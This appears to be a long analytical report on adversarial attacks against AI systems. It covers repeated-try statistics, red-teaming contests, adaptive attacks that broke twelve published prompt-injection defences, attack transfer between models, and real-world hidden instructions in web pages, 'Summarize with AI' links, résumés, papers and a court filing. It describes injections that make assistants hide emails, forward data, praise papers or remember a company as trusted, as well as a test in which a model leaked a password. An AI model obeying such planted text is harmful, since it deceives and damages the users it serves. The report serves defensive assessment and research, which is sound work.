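If the classifier returns only a label, changing one pixel usually leaves that label the same. The attacker can instead blend a picture that the model labels a castle with one that it doesn't, and search for the mixture at which the label flips. Each query halves the range left to search, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Close to that point, changing a single pixel can flip the label, so each further query shows which way one pixel pushes. Evasion needs little more than those directions, which take about 1,000 more queries. Copying the model also requires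 the relative sizes of the weights, which take about ten more queries each, or 10,000 in all. In this toy case, hiding the scores means that copying the model takes about ten times as many queries, while evading it takes hardly any more.

A neural network takes more queries, because the attacker has to measure its slopes afresh at every step.

A refusal from a language model may show only that one wording failed. But refusals come with explanations that can reveal more than a label would. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused a direct request for a password, then included the password while explaining how to encode it.

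Jain and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from seeing earlier answers. They used a language model as the attacker and gave it 15 tries at each of 36 contests across three tasks. It won 13 contests when it could see its previous tries and the replies, and none when it could not. The sample is small, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

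If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. A defence that cuts the chance per try to a tenth forces the attacker to make about ten times as many tries for the same overall chance. Limiting the number of tries also helps. An attacker allowed only 50 would have a 4.9% chance, but could get more tries by opening another account.

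The formula can be wrong in either direction because real tries aren't independent. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts. But when some targets are much harder than others, the formula overestimates how many will be broken. Suppose ten operators each run an assistant, and 1% of tries succeed against one assistant while none succeed against the other nine. The average success rate is 0.1% per try, so the formula predicts that 5,000 tries at each assistant would break nearly all ten, when they would actually break only one.

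*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) and *The Great Pretender* (2026) both deal with this by giving each harmful request its own success probability, θ. Tries are independent only once θ is fixed. The expected share of requests that succeed within n tries is then

1 − E[(1 − θ)ⁿ]

where E is the average over requests. This is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average θ, and the gap can be very large when n is large.

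Repeated tries made attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The large gap at a hundred tries suggests that some targets resisted almost every attack in the test.

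The number of attempts can also mislead if the attempts are nearly the same. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which a hundred "attempts" sent the same text to a model set to answer as consistently as possible. The paper recommends checking how many distinct responses came back. An operator who reads that a model survived 200 attempts should ask for that number too.

Developers often publish no such figure. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in 2026 and found that only Anthropic published injection rates for several numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, which doesn't show how well its model withstands repeated attempts.

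### One round or fifteen

Jain and colleagues built their benchmark, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, to measure persistence directly. It has 21 tasks, such as keeping a password secret or judging a paper by its reviewers' scores. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, and each pairing played every task five times, for 945 contests. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the earlier ones. The defender started afresh each round, as a chatbot does in a new conversation.

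In the first round, attackers won none of the contests against Opus or GPT-5.4 and 1.0% of those against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, they had won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the totals were still rising. (Jain and colleagues' abstract on the conference's website gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.) The pooled first-round rate was about 0.3%. Fifteen independent tries at that rate would produce a total of just under 5%, but the actual pooled total was 11.4%. That comparison rests on about three first-round successes, so the experiment with and without history is better evidence of learning.

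The averages hid large differences between tasks. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, attackers got the secret out of Opus in 30, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. On a task involving forged reviewer scores, Gemini lost 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 lost one and Opus none. Operators who choose between these models by overall score could easily pick the wrong one for their task.

Different attackers also found different weaknesses. Together, the three attacking models found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct working inputs as the best of them alone, with three times the effort. A company that tests its assistant with one automated tool may therefore find only about half of what a mixed group of attackers would.

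When the defender could also remember earlier rounds, attackers won 31.5% of contests on three tasks, down from 57.4%. Real attackers can take away the defender's advantage by opening a new session, though an operator can restore some of it by linking attempts from the same account.

### What thousands of people found

In public red-teaming contests, organisers invite people to attack a system and pay for successful attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models between 8 March and 6 April 2025, for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, set up 44 simulated workplaces. In one, a medical clerk's AI assistant had to avoid revealing patients' records to other patients. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

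More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The paper's headline rate is 12.7% because it is calculated per user session, and one session can contain many attempts. By that measure, indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct requests 5.7%. Every model eventually broke its rules on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them again. A single query produced violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks were already known to work, so a beginner starting without them would take much longer to succeed.

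A later contest focused on indirect injection and also required that the user not notice the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example much like the mail assistant. An attacker's email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which otherwise looks normal.

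In the contest, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37.

Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Few real attackers have either advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. They didn't test attackers who escalate over several messages. The success rate for each model stayed roughly constant as attempts accumulated, so hundreds of people working for two weeks didn't run out of successful attacks on any of them.

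Stronger models weren't reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rate and score on a hard science test was weak (−0.31) and could easily have been chance. Dziemian and colleagues attribute more of the difference to how each developer trains its models.

### Practising on a copy

Someone targeting a particular mail assistant can subscribe to the same product or download an open model, test attacks there for as long as necessary, and send the victim only one that worked. This avoids sending the victim a hundred failed emails, which might raise an alarm. If the attack transfers to the victim's assistant, a limit on the number of tries is much less useful.

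Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The replays worked in 125 of 186 trials (67%) against the same model, and in 44 of 372 (12%) against the other two models. Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, an attack that works on an exact copy of a model may still fail on the original.

Attacks transferred far more often from GPT-5.4 to Gemini than the other way, which the average doesn't show. Inputs that had worked against GPT-5.4 also worked against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had worked against Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

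Dziemian and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale when they ran 2,679 successful attacks against 15 models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. Participants may have reused tricks across models during the contest, which would inflate the transfer rates but wouldn't explain why attacks transferred so much better in one direction.

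An attacker who practises on a weak free model will therefore learn to break other weak models. This puts the many products built on cheap or open models at greater risk and gives users of the best-defended models some protection. The cheapest way to prepare an attack on a strong model is probably to pay for access to it.

Models from the same developer tend to have similar weaknesses. In the 2025 contest, this was true of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Shared training data and methods are an obvious explanation, though the contest couldn't separate their effects from those of other things the models have in common. An update can reduce the overlap. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

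Models from different developers share some weaknesses. In the 2026 contest, one participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks like these are the most worthwhile to develop, because an attacker does the work of discovery once and can then use the result against many products.

Transfer can also fail almost completely. In the test of road-sign attacks on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations had no effect. The attacks were developed on a public model that processed single images, but the cars used an unknown model in a system that retained earlier detections. An attack is less likely to transfer when the surrounding software differs as well as the model.

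### What happened to twelve defences

Developers often test a defence on a stored list of attacks, which shows how well it handles attacks written before it existed. Once the defence is in use, attackers will search for inputs that get past it. A defence can change which inputs work without reducing how many do, so an operator who adds a filter gives attackers a reason to start probing again.

Nasr and colleagues, whose paper is on the programme for USENIX Security 2026, carried out adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, choosing methods to suit each one. These methods included automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The table shows the share of test cases in which the automated attacks worked.

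| What the defence does | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for both |
| Adds instructions found by optimisation | RPO | 96–98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Puts a separate detector beside the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% for each |
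| Puts a separate detector beside the model | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden second check | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of stored attacks, and MetaSecAlign had reported 2%. Secrecy gave MELON limited protection, as hiding its design from the attacker lowered the attack success rate by 19 percentage points, to 76%.

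On a selected set of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on all of them. Automated methods also often need many queries. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known one that makes 256,000 queries to find a 20-token addition.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar result that spring for eight agent defences. The researchers' adaptive attacks succeeded against each defence in more than half of the test cases. One detector caught 61% of ordinary attacks, but after the researchers adapted the attacks to it, it caught 1% on one agent and 10% on the other. They used two small open models, full white-box access and 100 test cases, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a commercial product whose workings are hidden.

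Neither study measured how much the attacks would cost a criminal. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all. A defence that takes a day on a cluster of expensive processors to break fails their test, but it would still deter an attacker who expects to make $50. Their results refute the near-zero attack success rates in the original papers, but they don't show that the defences are worthless. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can stop unsophisticated attacks.

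### Training models to resist

Adversarial training shows the model attacks and teaches it the right response. The most thorough form changes the training problem itself, so that the model learns from the worst input an attacker could make out of each example:

f* = argmin over f of Σ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

Here δ is the attacker's change to a picture, and ε is the most that any pixel may change. The software looks for the most damaging δ for each picture, then adjusts the model to get that altered picture right, and repeats this as the model changes. Nasr and colleagues say that only training that includes the attack in this way has made image models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of change it covered.

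If the software takes ten steps to find each δ, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The model may also become less accurate on normal inputs. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides by the lead author of the NIST taxonomy, describes accuracy and robustness as goals that an organisation can't maximise together. In a linear model, this trade-off arises because limiting the effect of small changes requires shrinking the weights, including those on many faint features that help the model classify unaltered pictures.

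Language models pose a further difficulty because text has no equivalent of ε. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so a developer can't easily define the set of attacks to train against. The trained defences in the table learned from collections of examples, and attackers used inputs outside those collections.

Commercial developers have nevertheless made large gains. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on an indirect-injection benchmark. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0.2% of cases on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

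According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the benchmark uses 1,130 attack patterns in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and two government institutes. That sounds like a stored collection of attacks, the type of test on which the twelve defences had looked good. Anthropic also had the most to gain from the result. The improvement over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but 2.0% isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a determined attacker with 15 tries gets through.

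A model's ranking can change with the setting. Anthropic also tested its models as browser agents, with extended reasoning on and no additional safeguards. The share of successful attacks fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 0.93%, while Claude Mythos 5 was at 29.7%. On the other benchmark, Mythos 5 was the safer of the two, with 2.6% of attacks succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5.

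### Guarantees and their limits

For some models, it is possible to prove that no attack of a certain size will work. The previous section gave the most that an attacker can shift a linear model's score by changing each feature by up to ε. The label is therefore safe whenever

|s| > ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

In the earlier example, with ε at 0.02, the score could shift by at most 2.0. A picture with a score of −2.5 is therefore safe from any change within the ε limit, including changes nobody has thought of yet. Repeated attempts don't help the attacker, because p is exactly zero.

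The guarantee covers only changes within the limit. If the attacker can change each pixel by 0.03, the greatest shift is 3.0 and the picture is no longer safe. A sticker changes a few pixels by much more than that, so it needs a separate proof. For a neural network, the developer needs an upper bound on the slopes everywhere within the permitted range. Bounds that are easy to compute tend to be too cautious, so they guarantee safety only against very small changes.

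In a set of slides, Vassilev takes the bleaker view that impossibility results make security "intractable". This may be right about all possible attacks on a general-purpose model, but it doesn't rule out a proof about a narrow class of attacks on a particular model. Such a proof can be worth having if the class includes the attacks the operator is worried about.

### Adding filters

Filters appeal to operators because they require no change to the model. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% get past all three. But attackers can search for a message that passes all of them. Nasr and colleagues found such messages even when they combined several detectors.

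False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose an assistant reads a million emails a day, ten of them malicious, and its filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter will stop about 10,000 harmless emails to catch at most ten malicious ones. Many of the messages that got past the detectors looked like routine office instructions, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many ordinary work messages.

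Safeguards on commercial systems have produced useful but uneven gains. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface had succeeded by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards, so the choice of task made more difference than the safeguards did.

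The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against browser agents running Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, presumably with the safeguards that were missing from the 3.70% result. This is encouraging, but if the scenarios were a random sample, the true attack success rate could still be about 2%. The article also says that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

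### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A designer can also accept that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and build the system so that an attacker gains little when it does. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling what they do next. Vassilev mentions CaMeL, a 2025 design of this kind.

In a mail assistant built on this principle, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan, such as to find Anna's emails, summarise them and show the summary. A second model reads the emails but has no tools. Ordinary code carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data is allowed to go. An email from a stranger can still distort the summary, but it can't add a step that forwards the inbox to an outside address, because the plan was complete before anything read the email.

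Because code enforces the rule, this protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the email is. The attacker has to find an ordinary programming error or a permission the designer set too generously. But the protection also makes the assistant less useful. When a user asks the assistant to do whatever Anna's email requests, the next step depends on the email, so the designer must either block such tasks or require the user to approve each action.

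Telling the model which text to trust is a weaker measure. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph instructing the defending model to prefer the original task when later text contradicted it. Attackers won 110 of 270 contests without the paragraph and 70 with it. On two tasks involving false claims of authority, their wins fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to none. On the task of protecting a secret, they won 18 of 45 either way.

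The software around a model affects how often attacks succeed. Jain and colleagues also ran a competition in which 20 teams built defences around the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. The share of contests that attackers won was 26.5 percentage points higher against the worst defence than against the best.

### Can the weaknesses be fixed?

Comiter wrote in 2019 that attacks on AI come from inherent limitations in the algorithms that "currently cannot be fixed". He was right at the time if a general-purpose model counts as fixed only when no attack on it works, and no later evidence contradicts him. Hundreds of people broke every model in both large contests, and adaptive attackers got past all twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

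Repeated failure to build a robust model is evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't prove that the limitation is inherent, and the existing impossibility proofs rest on assumptions that real data may not meet. It is also misleading to say the weakness "cannot be fixed" when developers can greatly reduce it. On the browser test, Anthropic cut the share of successful attacks from 31.5% to 3.70% between one model and the next. At those rates, an attacker with one chance at each of a thousand users would expect 37 successes instead of 315. The improvement makes much less difference against an attacker who can try repeatedly on the same user and needs to succeed only once.

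Comiter's claim is least persuasive when applied to whole systems, because an operator can often take away the model's power to do harm. How far this is possible depends on the model's job. A mail assistant can summarise a hostile message without acting on it. But a spam filter, a face recognition gate or a car's sign reader has to base its decision on input the attacker controls, so separating data from authority can't protect it. Its operator needs a second source of evidence that the attacker can't alter at the same time, such as a car's radar or a human check of an identity document.

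## Commercial systems: who attacks them and how often

### Spam filters and content moderation

Spam filters were the first learning systems in mass use that people attacked every day. Mail providers adopted them widely in the early 2000s, and spammers soon learned to get sales pitches past them by adding innocent words. If a filter blocks any message that scores above zero, like the earlier toy example, a pitch that scores 3 gets through when the spammer adds 31 ordinary words that each subtract 0.1. Lowd and Meek tested this attack against two kinds of filter in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005). Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through, and a spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only 30.

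The same trick worked years later on the antivirus program Cylance. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes how researchers studied the program, found text that it associated with trusted software, and added that text to malicious files, which Cylance then passed as harmless. The researchers could do this because the company sold the program to home users, so anyone could take a copy apart.

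In 2023 Google said that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of unwanted emails, or nearly 15 billion a day. If Google's figures are right, up to 15 million a day still got through. Much of the unwanted mail is ordinary bulk advertising whose senders made no special effort to fool the filter. Even so, spam filtering provides more evidence than any other application of machine learning that people will probe a widely used system and that some of them will succeed.

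Content moderation has a similar history, though the people who get past the filters are a more mixed group. In March 2019 a gunman used Facebook to stream his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand. The company said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. The other 300,000, or one in five, got onto the site at least briefly. Facebook later counted more than 800 visually distinct versions and said some users had kept editing the video to defeat its detection. But other people shared copies they had recorded from a screen, so the 300,000 weren't all deliberate attempts to evade the filters.

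Many people who evade moderation don't think of themselves as attackers. Users of video apps write "unalive" because they believe the software will hide posts that contain "kill". Some of them are discussing their own mental health, but the filter still produces a result its operator didn't intend.

Because filters exist to stop people from doing something, they are a favourable case for the claim that widely used AI systems are attacked. Applications built on language models are a better test, since most of them have some other purpose.

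### Three counts of hidden instructions

In 2026 three groups published counts of text planted for AI systems to read. Google scanned public web pages. Microsoft (2026) looked at links that open an AI assistant with a request already typed in. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined job applications held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. None of the three measured how many attempts worked.

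| | Web pages | "Summarize with AI" buttons | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Monthly Common Crawl snapshots of 2–3 billion pages | Links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic | 196,682 résumés in two collections, the older going back to July 2019 |
| Method | A search for known phrases, then sorting by a language model, then human review | Review of the requests that the links contained | Rules that find invisible text, then a language model that judges its purpose |
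| Result | 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025 | 50 distinct requests from 31 companies | 2,030 résumés flagged, or 1.03% |
| What is missing | The number of cases on either date | How many people received or clicked the links | Whether the text changed any decision |

The 32% rise is hard to interpret without the missing count of malicious pages, because an increase from 50 to 66 and one from 50,000 to 66,000 are both 32%. Google also warns that its search misses unusual wording and that Common Crawl leaves out most social media. A simple search also produces mostly false alarms, because so many pages that contain these phrases are articles about prompt injection, so Google added the second and third steps.

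Most of what remained was fairly harmless. Some authors wanted visiting assistants to change their tone or add context to a summary, and others wanted their business recommended over its rivals. One author tried to send AI agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google did find instructions to steal data or delete a user's files, but it judged most of them to be experiments or pranks and thought the file deletion was unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

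The security company Forcepoint found more worrying cases at about the same time. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, one page held complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money, and another tried to steer agents to a donation link. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected that the sites' owners were using shared tools.

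### Businesses that want a recommendation

Microsoft's cases have the clearest commercial motive. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. When a reader clicks it, an assistant opens with a request to summarise the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations. This is memory poisoning, which before these cases had mostly been limited to researchers' demonstrations.

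All 31 senders were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools marketed as a way to get a website cited by chatbots, so a company could adopt it by installing a plugin. People who used these tools probably saw them as marketing, like the tricks used to rank higher in search results.

We can infer little about the effect from these numbers, because Microsoft counted distinct requests, and one link could have gone to ten people or ten million. Microsoft says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred when it tested them.

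Figures like these also grow as people repeat them. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary that gives the number as "over 50 companies". In fact, 50 was the number of requests, which 31 companies wrote.

### What the résumé study found

In the résumé study, about 139 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions to an AI, though people often cite the study as showing that 1% of applicants hide them. Instructions made up 9.5% of the 993 flagged cases in the newer collection and 4.3% of the 1,037 in the older one. In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was only lists of skills, invented experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement.

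Hiding keywords in résumés is also an older practice than using language models to screen them. Zhang and colleagues found hidden keywords in résumés from 2019, when employers mainly used conventional software that searched for matching words. An applicant who hid "Python" in white type that year was targeting that kind of search, not a language model. The practice continued because it also suits the newer systems, which often sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. A false skill goes straight into the right field, whereas an instruction may get lost in the sorting.

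The trend is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests when it reports that prevalence rose noticeably over the past one to two years. In the older collection, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell back to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer collection, it fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025, although the estimated number of such résumés kept growing because more people were applying. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rate fell because applicants became more cautious as employers caught on.

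In a sample checked by hand, about 86% of the résumés that Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged were genuine cases. If that holds throughout, about 1,750 of the 2,030 cases were genuine and the rate was 0.9%. They still call their figure a conservative lower bound, because the detector also misses cases. They checked 100 résumés that two detectors had passed as clean and found nothing hidden, but that result is compatible with up to 3% of such résumés containing something hidden, about three times the rate they reported.

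The hireEZ data couldn't show whether the trick helps anyone. *ResumeShield* (2026) summarises controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. When many did, the advantage collapsed, which makes sense because a ranking can't put everyone first. The practice could therefore become common and still do little for the people who use it, while making the screening less useful to the employer.

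### Authors and litigants

People also do this when they suspect that an AI system will judge their writing. In July 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, the newspaper Nikkei Asia found hidden text in research papers by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. The text was an instruction to any AI model reviewing the paper to be favourable. Reviewers are supposed to read papers themselves, but some were pasting them into chatbots, as authors had guessed. Zhicheng Lin later studied the affair and identified 18 such manuscripts.

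Some of the authors said they had set a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin didn't believe them, because a trap would tell the AI to refuse the job, whereas these instructions asked for praise.

Eighteen manuscripts are very few among the hundreds of thousands of papers that scientists post each year, but the trick can work. A University of Turin team led by Federico Torrielli put hidden text into 100 real papers, ran them through ChatGPT and Gemini, and collected 42,000 outputs. Instructions to make the review more positive succeeded more than 98% of the time on both. This was a laboratory test of chatbots asked to write the whole review. It doesn't show how many real reviews changed, which depends on how many reviewers hand over the job and accept the result.

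In July 2026 a man representing himself in a lawsuit against a weight-loss surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion with instructions scattered through it in tiny white type. They told any AI model that processed the document to agree with it. The court noticed that his filings had more white space than usual, warned him, and held a hearing. On 6 August the judge sanctioned him, ruling that the attempt was improper even though it had failed. The man told the news site 404 Media that it had been an "audit" of whether the court used AI, an explanation similar to that of the authors who said they were setting traps.

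That same July, a Stanford researcher hiring a laboratory technician found that several résumés contained white text telling an AI to advance the candidate.

These people could do this without knowing any machine learning. They needed only a word processor, a personal stake in the outcome and a suspicion that software would read the document first. In the court case, there is no sign that an AI system read the filing, so people may attack systems that an organisation doesn't have. An employer, journal or court that starts using a language model to sort documents should expect a small share of them to contain hidden text from the beginning, since some applicants were hiding keywords years before language models were used this way.

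### Accusations of model copying

Companies have published much larger numbers for extraction. Developers call it distillation when they train one model on another's answers, and they routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over who may use another company's model this way.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of running more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had recognised the traffic by its volume, repetitiveness and narrow focus on valuable skills such as coding. It also said that MiniMax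 moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The article covers Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which names seven Chinese developers in all.

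The two figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. If the June figure covered everything up to the day the press reported it, the remaining 123 million exchanges would have taken place in about 37 days. That is an average of 3.3 million a day, but Anthropic put the daily peak at just under 3 million. The June figure therefore probably covered a shorter period, or Anthropic later linked more accounts to Alibaba. Neither explanation implies bad faith, but such totals depend heavily on which accounts the accuser decides to include.

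Some of the September claims concern ordinary customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed about 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude in ten days and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model, Kimi. If that is true, businesses that used Kimi had their text sent to a company they hadn't chosen. Anthropic also says that another developer, Zhipu, first targeted Anthropic's most advanced model, Fable, found it too well defended, and switched to the older Opus 4.6. That would fit O'Donnell's model of Macs and PCs, which predicts that better defences on one product push attackers to another.

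In the same month, three US agencies supported the accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six firms, five of which were also on Anthropic's list, and said the activity had begun by the end of 2024. It listed Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT and the Grok models as targets along with Claude. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. According to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, Google's threat researchers reported more broadly that hackers were increasingly targeting AI companies' models and source code. That includes conventional break-ins, so it doesn't show whether copying models through their answers in particular is increasing.

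AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the US claims groundless, said that companies everywhere use distillation, and accused Washington of wanting a monopoly. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (Zhipu's name abroad) did not immediately respond to AP's questions. In June, the state-run Global Times had published a rebuttal, Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). It relied on an expert who had previously run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later added to its list.

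Anthropic, the accuser, isn't neutral either. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently favoured export restrictions to slow China's progress in AI, and the accusations help that argument. Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’* quotes critics, including Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, calling Anthropic hypocritical because it trained its own models on other people's writing. That is a fair reason to have less sympathy for Anthropic, but it has no bearing on whether the exchanges took place.

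The Chinese replies mostly defend distillation and question the Americans' motives. They don't offer a different count or another explanation for the accounts. This and the agencies' advisory make it likely that large-scale copying occurred. The exact totals and the attribution to particular companies rest on logs that outsiders can't inspect. Each exchange was more than an attempt, because the accused companies got an answer. But they wanted a better model, and nobody outside those companies can say how much the answers contributed to one.

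### The sceptics' reading of the record

Two papers published before most of this evidence argue that the danger to ordinary companies is small. Raff and colleagues looked for attacks in which someone outside a university set out to do harm, and found eight. They drew mainly on a list of case studies kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and added some well-known papers.

Three of the eight were academic experiments: copying a translation service, wearing a printed pattern on a hat to confuse face recognition, and fooling a speaker verification system. Three were weaknesses that outsiders found and disclosed. One was in a spam filter made by Proofpoint. Researchers built a copy of the filter from information it left in emails, then used the copy to find messages the original would accept. Other parts of Proofpoint's system still worked.

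Only two cases involved someone acting for gain. In 2011 Google presented evidence that Microsoft's search engine was copying its results, which Microsoft denied. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a face recognition check at a government tax office and collected $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues argue that a fingerprint check or in-person registration would have stopped much of this fraud, so even the most expensive case on their list didn't require a more robust model.

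They support the argument with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy a company loses by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust one makes only its usual errors, and that all errors cost the same. The two error rates are then

ordinary: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

robust: 1 − A + z

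They are equal when z = A × p. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If only one résumé in 1,400 contains instructions, the limit is about 0.07 points. If half of a spam filter's inputs are attacks, it could lose up to 47.5 points.

The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the break-even loss becomes

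z = k p A / (1 − p + k p)

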